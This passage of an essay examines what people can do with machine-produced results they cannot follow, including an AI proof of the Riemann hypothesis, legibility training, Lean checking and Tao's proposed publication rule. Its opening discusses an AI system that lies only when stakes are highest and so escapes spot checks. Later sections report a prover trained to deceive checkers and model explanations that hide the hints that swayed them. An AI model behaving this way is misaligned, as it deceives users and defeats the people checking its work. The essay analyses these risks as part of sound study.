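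People can make such behaviour risky by hiding which answers they will check. If they check a random 5% and the system gives 100 false answers, it has only about a 0.6% chance of escaping detection. But a system that lies only once, when the stakes are highest, escapes 95% of the time. Making a test look like ordinary use also helps. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. Neither method works for advice about pensions, because a capable system could recognise that nobody can check the advice for decades.

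Some machines give people no reason for this suspicion. DeepMind's weather model learned by reducing its errors on past weather, and chess engines improve by winning games. Nobody rewarded either for being believed. This is harder to say about language models, which write the arguments people can't follow, because developers train them partly on human approval.

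## Rewriting machine arguments so that people can follow them

If people can't test a machine's conclusion or trust its source, they could ask for an argument they can follow. Machines that write faster than people read can do much of the rewriting, so an argument nobody can follow today may be readable in a few weeks.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October release included a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that every zero it covers has real part exactly ½. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is that none of these real parts exceeds some fixed number below 1. Before October nobody had proved this for any such number, not even 0.999999. OpenAI's model proved it for 7/8 in a manuscript, and *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) restates the manuscript's main theorem.

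Ignoring smaller factors, a limit of ½ means the number of primes up to 10²⁴ can differ from its expected value by about 10¹², whereas a limit of 7/8 allows a difference of about 10²¹. But many theorems need only some limit below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences follow from this weaker statement.

On 19 October, 13 days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked out how the proof works, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. Two of these experts, Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, had a head start because the proof uses techniques they had developed for a different problem. The proof connects old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new ones. Dunn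 called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Four days later, Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Dunn believed one of OpenAI's two manuscripts was correct, and that he and others were still reviewing the proof and its sources. They wanted to know why the model's arguments work and how far its method can be extended.

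Other people soon changed the argument. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the limit below 7/8, and *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gives a new proof that uses a different number system. Modifying an argument used to be good evidence that a person followed it, but the evidence is weaker here because OpenAI's Codex helped to search for the improved limits, and a GPT model wrote the first proof in the second paper from the author's idea.

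The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is another encouraging case. In Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*, a mathematician who worked on it explained the main idea in a few sentences. People had already tried to build point patterns from algebraic number fields, systems of numbers that extend the fractions. OpenAI's model used fields of ever higher degree, a measure of their complexity, which made the number of equal distances grow faster than Paul Erdős had expected. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

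These are two of the most famous results AI has produced, so they attracted experts who were willing to drop other work. An obscure theorem from the same October release might be just as easy to explain, but years might pass before anyone tries to explain it.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

In 2023 Alex Kontorovich described a nightmare in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. Macbeth (2025) quoted him in *Proofs and the tools they use*, a talk on AI-written proofs. Alpöge released a proof 17 times as long as the one Kontorovich imagined.

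Much of that length was unnecessary. Landymore reports that Alpöge admitted letting the prose version grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that he bet most of it wasn't needed. According to Rubinstein, Sernau's 76,000-line rewriting also has a readable edition, which is almost four times as long, at about 300,000 lines. Shortening an argument therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to follow.

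*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated website, divides the proof into 14 components and sums it up in three steps:

1. A certain sum over the prime numbers stays below a limit.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part greater than ½, the sum would exceed that limit. So there is no such zero.
3. Zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of ½. A zero at 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, so there are none below ½ either.

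Anyone can follow the last step, and a mathematics student could learn the second. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how the limit arises from estimating the same quantity in two ways. As a made-up example, suppose one argument shows that the quantity is at least 90, and another shows that it is at most 100 − mR. R measures how far the sum over primes exceeds its expected value, and m is the number of links in a chain of similar constructions. R is then at most 10/m. For primes up to x, the chain has about √x links, so R is at most about 10/√x, which is roughly the limit the Riemann hypothesis requires. Claude suggested the length of the chain, according to Fukui (2026) in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, an essay by a psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics.

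The real estimates contain many error terms, and Liu's paper runs to about 700 pages. It follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics and does not refer to the Lean code. Someone reading 20 pages a day could finish it in 35 working days, but would need 12 years for the 60,000 pages that Alpöge and Claude drafted. Liu wrote the paper with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the kernels that accepted the Lean code did not check its prose. A mistake in the prose would make the explanation wrong but would not cast doubt on the theorem.

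The shorter accounts leave out the hard part. Michael Rubinstein had a 164-page guide ready the day after the release, written with three companies' models, and a 265-page version a day later. The guide works through the simplest case in full but reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that also assumes the crucial arithmetic estimate. By early December, readers could choose between these incomplete accounts and a complete one as long as several textbooks.

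The proof's breadth may be a bigger obstacle than its length. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described it as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to map five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spreads over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the software sorted the steps largely by file names, so the numbers are rough. A specialist can use such a map to find the parts she is equipped to read, but it doesn't explain them.

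Fukui also reports that three mathematicians, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman, have proposed a Polymath project, in which many mathematicians collaborate openly online. One of its aims is a human-readable proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Alpöge has promised to write the argument up properly himself once he understands it better.

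### Masullo's draft

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published another claimed proof, by the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Vakil and Masullo had planned to spend a year on editing and review before publishing it. Masullo said he had not used AI. He had worked on the proof for 12 years, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026), and Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) presented him as a possible second discoverer.

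The draft has 940 pages. Torres reports that within hours, readers using AI models had found what they said were problems in it. It remains a claimed proof unless Masullo can resolve them. When the draft appeared, it was far shorter than anything Alpöge and Claude had written in prose, but Liu's account is now even shorter.

Masullo's draft has the opposite strengths to Alpöge's code. A person wrote it for other people to read, but nobody has established that it is correct. Someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true should rely on the code, even though almost nobody can follow it.

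### Rewarding models for being followed

Developers can also train models to write clearly in the first place, instead of rewriting proofs after they are finished. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models for *legibility*, which is how easily a given reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*).

A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. The researchers rewarded the prover for correct solutions that scored highly when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that scored highly when it played a "sneaky" role. They knew the right answers, so they could train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover in both roles against the improved verifier,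 and repeated the process for several rounds.

The verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check the solutions also became better at judging the helpful prover's work, although nobody had trained the prover on their verdicts. But they became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, so the same training also produces a prover that is good at deceiving people.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, it became more accurate, but people in a hurry made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before. A round of training for legibility produced only about half the gain in accuracy, a difference the researchers called a *legibility tax*.

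Whether legibility is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose a model trained only for accuracy gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and its user catches 2 of the 10 mistakes. A more legible model gets 80 right, but she catches 15 of its 20 mistakes. She acts on every answer she doesn't reject. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the accurate model is better, with a net gain of 82 against 75. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the legible model is better, with a net gain of 35 against 18.

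School problems are an easy test, because the people checking the solutions could have solved the problems unaided. The method also needs known answers to train the verifier. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate training without known answers in 2026, but their critic's role was to catch mistakes, and nobody measured whether people found the solutions easier to follow.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a model trained mainly by rewarding right answers wrote reasoning that was hard to read and switched between languages. The company trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with an added reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

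Mathematicians can avoid most of the tax by having one model search for a proof in whatever style works best and another rewrite it for people. If the proof is in Lean, a kernel can check the new version as strictly as the old one, so an error introduced in the rewriting would not go unnoticed. Sernau's editions went through this process, and *ImProver*, which Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues presented in 2025, applies it to Lean proofs automatically. Somebody still has to ask people whether they find the new version easier, because a program cannot check that.

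### How much to leave to the computer

A proof can be short and still teach its reader nothing. Heather Macbeth, who works on Lean, argued in her talk that the style of a proof's automation affects how much people understand. One of her examples is a problem from a 1990 American competition, which asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

Macbeth's version of the proof first clears the denominators, then uses a standard algorithm to show that (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0. A reader can see why by multiplying the equation by all three denominators. Nearly everything cancels, leaving −64(x − 13)(x + 3) = 0. So x is 13 or −3, and only 13 is positive.

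Macbeth's proof has few steps, and each one uses a standard algorithm for a clearly defined task. Readers do not have to follow the algebra inside a step, but they know what it is for and could redo it by hand. Macbeth says this style is hard for people to write but easy for them to read.

She compared it with proofs by several AI systems. Much of the text in one proof was irrelevant because the system did not account for how much Lean's commands could do on their own, and she saw the same weakness in other examples. Those systems earned rewards only for producing a proof, not for making it short or clear. Her talk was in April 2025, and newer systems may write better Lean, but the reward would still have to include clarity to encourage this.

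An expert can follow "apply this known theorem" as a single step, but a student may need to see the theorem's proof. A machine can write a separate version of the argument for each of them, which a human author rarely has time to do.

### Explanations written after the fact

A readable explanation may have little to do with how the machine reached its conclusion. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions, then looked at cases where a model had changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint in only a quarter of those cases.

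In mathematics this hardly matters. Liu's account proves the theorem if every step is right, even if Claude found the original proof in a completely different way.

Whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons matters much more when people can't check the conclusion separately. Suppose a model recommends a drug mainly because its training data were full of the manufacturer's leaflets, then writes a clear explanation that cites three favourable trials. Every sentence may be true, and a doctor may follow all of it. But the explanation doesn't show that the model weighed the trials, and it may leave out two unfavourable ones. The doctor has to look for what is missing, as she would with a salesman's explanation.

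Seeing the machine's actual reasoning might not help people either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher responds to an OpenAI proof that took the researcher's own paper as its starting point. The researcher found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". The document goes straight from the problem statement to the crucial construction, with no explanation of where the idea came from.

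### Theorems with no short proof

Rewriting can fail because no short version exists. In 1936 Kurt Gödel stated his *speed-up theorem*, which compares a formal system for arithmetic with a stronger one that can also reason about sets of numbers. The theorem holds for any function f that a computer can calculate, such as 2ⁿ or something that grows far faster. For infinitely many theorems that both systems can prove, if the shortest proof in the stronger system takes n steps, the shortest proof in the weaker one takes more than f(n). If f(n) is 2ⁿ, one of these theorems whose shortest proof takes 100 steps in the stronger system would take more than 10³⁰ steps in the weaker.

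A sentence that refers to itself illustrates the argument. Let S be "No proof of S in arithmetic has fewer than 10²⁴ symbols." If arithmetic had a proof of S that short, S would be false, and arithmetic would have proved a false statement. So if arithmetic proves only true statements, S has no proof that short, and S is therefore true. One can also prove S within arithmetic, by checking every text of fewer than 10²⁴ symbols and showing that none is a proof of S, but that would take unimaginably long. The first argument for S is short because it assumes that arithmetic proves only true statements, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

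No amount of rewriting within arithmetic would make the proof of S readable. There is also no general way to tell in advance how long a proof must be. If a computer could use the length of a statement to calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could settle any question in arithmetic by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can settle every question in arithmetic.

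But the theorem doesn't show how common such cases are among the theorems people care about. S was constructed only to make the point, but there are more natural examples, such as a statement that the logician Harvey Friedman found about sequences of branching diagrams called trees. The number of symbols in its shortest proof in arithmetic is larger than a tower of 1,000 twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). A tower of just five twos is a number with almost 20,000 digits. The same statement has a short proof in a stronger system that mathematicians accept without hesitation.

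Machines could not use proofs of that size either, because they could not write them down. Machines would leave people permanently behind only where the shortest proof is too long for a person but not for a computer, perhaps between a hundred thousand and a trillion lines. Gödel's theorem does not show whether any famous open problem has a shortest proof in that range.

A machine's first proof of a theorem can be far longer than necessary, so its length doesn't show whether the theorem has a proof short enough for people to follow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced on 20 November was 17 million lines long, and five days later there was one of 76,000 lines. The classification of finite simple groups is more likely to lack a short proof, since mathematicians have spent decades on a second, simpler proof and are still writing it.

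## What a result is good for when nobody understands it

Mathematicians may wait years for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they can follow, and some other theorems may have no such proof. In the meantime they have the theorem, and what they can do with it depends on what each use requires people to understand.

| Use of a result | What someone has to understand |
|---|---|
| Settling a question | The statement |
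| Removing an assumption from other theorems | The statement, and exactly what those theorems assumed |
| Supplying an algorithm or a counterexample | How to run it or test it |
| Guiding a decision | The statement, and how it bears on the choice |
| Suggesting new ideas | The main ideas of the argument |
| Teaching the subject | The argument |
| Answering for the claim | Whatever the person has to answer for |

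### Theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians used the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had proved it. They proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X is true", so a proof of the hypothesis also proves X. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, from the fact-checking page plusbeauxjours, puts the number of such theorems in the hundreds. Mathematicians can drop the "if" from these theorems without reading the proof's 17 million lines of code.

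Lowell Schoenfeld proved one of these theorems in 1976. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the standard estimate by less than √x × ln x / (8π) for any x of at least 2,657. For x = 1,000,000, this allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is 130, according to plusbeauxjours. Anyone with a computer can count the primes up to a million, but nobody can count those up to 10⁴⁰. The theorem shows that, if the hypothesis is true, the estimate for 10⁴⁰ is right to about 17 significant digits.

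Someone still has to check what each theorem assumed. Alpöge's release covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, as Fukui notes. Dirichlet L-functions are relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians can use to study, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Some theorems assume more. The decimal for 1/7 repeats after six digits, which is the longest possible for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that infinitely many primes have reciprocals with the longest possible repeating decimal, provided that a version of the hypothesis holds for another family of functions. The November theorems do not cover that family. To remove Hooley's assumption, someone would probably have to extend the November proof, which requires knowing how it works.

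Dropping an assumption often changes little in practice. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, the Miller–Rabin test for primes can be made certain by trying every number up to 2(ln n)² instead of a few random ones. For a 617-digit number, that takes about four million rounds, when the chance of error is already negligible after 20 random rounds. Computer scientists have also had a different test since 2002 that is certain without any hypothesis. Most of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already followed from the quasi-Riemann result of October.

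Refuting an assumption has the opposite effect. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many theorems have the form "if this hypothesis is true, problem X has no fast algorithm". These theorems are still true, but they are no longer a reason to think X is hard. Researchers can see this without following the refutation, although they might have to study it to find out whether X has a fast algorithm.

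### Two proofs that VP and VNP differ

The conjecture that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026 is about the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 100 rows, a computer can find the determinant in about a million steps, but the best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method can compute the permanent with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. VP is, roughly, the class of problems that can be solved with that few operations. VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent, so the conjecture implies that VP and VNP differ.

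The finding settles whether Valiant was right, but few people had wondered about that, and Quanta Magazine describes the finding as of interest mostly to complexity theorists for now. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp((ln n)^(4/3)), apart from an unspecified constant in the exponent. This bound eventually overtakes every polynomial. But if the constant were 1, it would overtake n³, which is about the number of steps needed for a determinant, only for tables with more than 500 billion rows. OpenAI's bound is even weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Someone with a real table therefore learns very little from either bound about how long the calculation must take.

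Complexity theorists learned more from the new result, even before they had studied the proofs. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in the field, from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He raised it to 96% after the new result, though he admitted that he understood little of the proofs so far. He based the change on the statement of the result and what he already knew about how the two problems are related.

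Aaronson would need much more to use the proofs as a model for attacking P ≠ NP. Complexity theorists have shown that several families of methods cannot prove P ≠ NP, so they want to know how the new arguments avoid these obstacles. Aaronson thinks he can see how the arguments avoid one obstacle. He expects a similar explanation for another, but he doesn't know it yet.

The same post describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song reported that AI had generated the main ideas. They then verified and simplified the argument. A programmer could run the algorithm without reading the argument, but she would gain little speed because the best earlier method was already within a tiny factor of the ideal.

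### An attack on lattice cryptography

A result about ciphers can matter to people who would never read a paper on complexity theory. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the shortest step between two of its points can be extremely hard. Some ciphers meant to resist quantum computers rely on this difficulty. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on such ciphers, based on results that an internal Claude model had found, with proofs checked by the program Lean. The Record's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

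The attack is a *quasi-polynomial* quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. Quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. For example, when n is 1,024, n raised to the power log₂ n is 2¹⁰⁰, which is tiny compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ but still more than 10³⁰. An algorithm can therefore be a great theoretical advance and still be useless for breaking ciphers in practice. According to Quanta Magazine, this one would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, and the cipher it could break is not in wide use.

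Officials had to decide quickly whether to keep the new American encryption standards, which also use lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the standards. It advised people to keep moving to ciphers that resist quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

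An official can make this decision without following the proof. She needs to know which lattices the attack works on and how large a computer it requires, and she can ask cryptographers how that compares with the ciphers in use. But the panel also expects the attack to improve. No kernel can check that forecast, because it isn't part of the theorem. To judge how far the attack could improve, people have to understand which parts of the method are essential and which are wasteful.

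She also needs an exact statement. According to Quanta Magazine, people speculated online over the preceding holiday weekend that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break encryption around the world. Until Anthropic published its results, nobody outside the company could use them to make sensible decisions.

### Answers and understanding

Many mathematicians don't think settling questions is the main point of their work. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), argued that what they produce is human understanding. He observed that people new to computers might print the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want the list. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected people's desire to understand a proof as well as know the answer, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem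 was true.

As a young man, Thurston quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", although many interesting questions remained. Thurston thought this was partly because his papers were so hard to read that they discouraged newcomers. He had also assumed that other people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes on his ways of thinking to about 1,200 people, and many of them ran seminars on the notes.

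This is one man's explanation of why people left a field, but Terence Tao has a similar worry about AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao writes that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may then stop telling each other what they are working on.

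Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, pointed out in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston was an extraordinarily powerful mathematician and should be careful about generalising from his own needs. He may have got what he needed from informal explanations, but less gifted mathematicians may depend more on a literature they can trust. Lean can make theorems trustworthy regardless of who or what proved them.

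David Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians create value mainly by inventing concepts, and that a hard theorem used to be good evidence that its author had invented one. Bessis is known for proving a classical conjecture, but he thinks more highly of two definitions he wrote along the way. If AI can prove hard theorems without producing concepts that people can use, a theorem is no longer evidence of understanding.

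Bessis's example is Math Inc, a company that used AI to produce about 200,000 lines of Lean code for a famous theorem on packing spheres. Volunteers had been working for years on a version that other people could build on, and because the company finished first, they had little reward for completing theirs. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible library and a collection of correct theorems whose proofs no human has ever understood, which he calls "Mathslop". He thinks Mathslop adds nothing to mathematicians' shared body of ideas but may still have "significant residual value". For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood would still establish all the theorems that had assumed it.

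The value of a proof that nobody understands depends on the theorem. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made the real proof important. Hardly any other theorem depends on Fermat's, but mathematicians have used the methods of Andrew Wiles's proof ever since. An opaque proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth more because so many theorems depend on it. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that a main reason for interest in this problem, too, was the hope that a proof would contain techniques for other problems.

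A machine could reuse those techniques even if no person understood them, and people could then collect one correct theorem after another. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Akshay Venkatesh describes how this might change mathematics. Concepts let people "fit big arguments into our small minds", he writes, and machines can do some of the same work. For one of his papers, he and his colleagues built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but they would not have built it if they could have got the answer from a machine. If people skipped such theories often enough, he thinks, today's mathematicians and those of the near future might find each other almost unintelligible.

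Something similar happened to Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher who solved an old problem of Gauss's in 1952. Other mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, and found that it was essentially valid only after they had proved the result in other ways. Venkatesh suggests they may have disregarded it partly because Heegner built on an explicit style of calculation that had gone out of fashion. Mathematicians have since developed an important theory from his approach, but the ideas he had written down were of little use to anyone until somebody understood them.

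### Who can answer for the proof

On the day Alpöge released his code, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it. It added that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. Checks by the kernels soon left very little doubt about correctness, but the objection about responsibility does not depend on that doubt.

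A mathematician who takes responsibility for a theorem normally vouches that it is true and can explain why. The people who vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and ran the kernels can vouch for it, and they have published logs that others can reproduce, but this work doesn't enable them to explain why it is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, a few days after the release, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

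In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede explain the value of a traditional proof in terms of trust. Mathematicians often take each other's word, but a proof gives them reasons that don't depend on anybody's word, because in principle they can check it alone. Someone who runs a kernel on the Riemann proof no longer has to trust Alpöge or Anthropic, but she still doesn't get those reasons. "Empty" seems too strong for a result that settles a question from 1859, but it fairly describes what most readers can learn about prime numbers from the code.

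Outside mathematics, it is harder to vouch for a claim without being able to explain it. An engineer who approves a bridge must recognise when a calculation no longer applies, for example because the builders have changed the steel. If she knows only that a machine's calculation was correct, she can vouch for the original design but may not be able to vouch for the bridge after such a change.

The Association for Human Mathematics also fears that scientists will come to depend on machines that AI companies control. Anyone can keep a copy of the Riemann proof, so Anthropic cannot take the theorem back. But a number theorist who cannot follow the proof has to ask a machine to extend it to the functions in Hooley's theorem, and a company decides who may use the best machines and at what price. If she understood the proof, she could at least try to extend it herself.

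### Tao's rule

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides what mathematicians want from solving a problem into several stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it, and finally work the result into the standard theory of the field, where it gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. People can find and verify a proof without understanding it, but they have to understand it to do the rest.

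Tao therefore suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it.

This is a sensible rule for journals. Mathematicians read journals partly for ideas, and referees have too little time to extract the ideas from a proof when its authors can't. The rule also gives somebody a reason to explain the proof. McBurnett quotes Tao's proposal to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people understand results. That would also help the volunteers whom Math Inc overtook. The rule need not exclude large collaborations. Live Science quotes a remark that nobody understands all of some 20-author papers, but each author understands a part, so together they could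 give the talk.

The rule would be a bad way to decide what people know. Number theorists would have to keep writing "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" in front of hundreds of theorems, even though they have better evidence for the hypothesis than for many results in journals. A counterexample to a conjecture would normally satisfy the rule, because a person can show what it is and why it works without knowing how the machine found it.

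The rule fits teaching better than it fits knowledge. Students often use theorems without having seen the proofs, and an engineering student can learn a calculus formula as a fact. But a future mathematician has to learn how to think, and even a polished explanation may not teach her that. Tao observes that human authors leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. AI writing can make hard and routine steps look equally easy. He recalls his frustration with a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, and says struggling with such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) quotes Tao's view that teachers should "tightly restrict the use of AI tools", and proposes applying the rule about talks to students' final projects.

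### A cure that nobody can explain

Someone who is ill wants to get well, and a drug that works is worth having whether or not anyone knows why it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it relieves pain until 1971. Withholding it until then would have been cruel. Even Thurston's list of primes is what some people want, such as a programmer who needs a prime for a cipher. On this view, mathematicians are unusual in caring so much about explanations, and they shouldn't expect everyone else to wait for one before using a result.

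A cure that nobody understands is useful if people can test it and keep using it in the same conditions, but it is less reliable when conditions change. From 1795 the Royal Navy issued lemon juice to prevent scurvy, without knowing that it worked because it contained vitamin C. Because nobody knew which feature of lemons mattered, the navy switched in the 1860s to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, so few people noticed the problem until sailors on a British Arctic expedition fell ill in 1875 and 1876. Some doctors then began to doubt that fruit juice prevented scurvy at all.

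An unexplained theorem is safer to rely on than an unexplained cure. The theorem's statement includes all its conditions, so a change in circumstances can't make it false, and people can use it for as long as they keep a record of it. They have to keep testing the cure, because it may depend on conditions nobody has identified.

Ted Chiang's short story *The Evolution of Human Science* (2000) extends the case of the unexplained cure to all of science. It is written as a scientific journal editorial from a time when modified people called metahumans do all original research. They share their findings through a direct brain-to-brain link that ordinary people cannot use, so human journals print second-hand translations that baffle even the most brilliant readers. The editor doesn't deny that people benefit from metahuman science. Some human scientists have given up, and the others interpret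 what the metahumans write and take apart what they build, much like the intellectuals in Turing's lecture.

Humans in this world can still use results for nearly everything that requires only a statement or a working device. They have the answers and the inventions, but no human can expect to add an original idea. Critics in the story compare the interpreters to people studying how to smelt bronze when they could buy steel tools. That comparison is fair if the interpreters only want tools. The editor answers that humans and metahumans are not competing, and that human research could still produce something metahumans might never think to look for, such as a treatment that would gradually raise an ordinary person's intelligence to the metahuman level.

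The editor's reply adds a reason for wanting to understand, one that a patient might share. People who cannot follow any of the science can still enjoy its results, but they would find it hard to notice a question that matters to them and that nobody has asked. Today's machines have mostly worked on questions people chose. Riemann, Valiant and Erdős each knew enough about their subjects to ask such questions decades before a machine could answer them.
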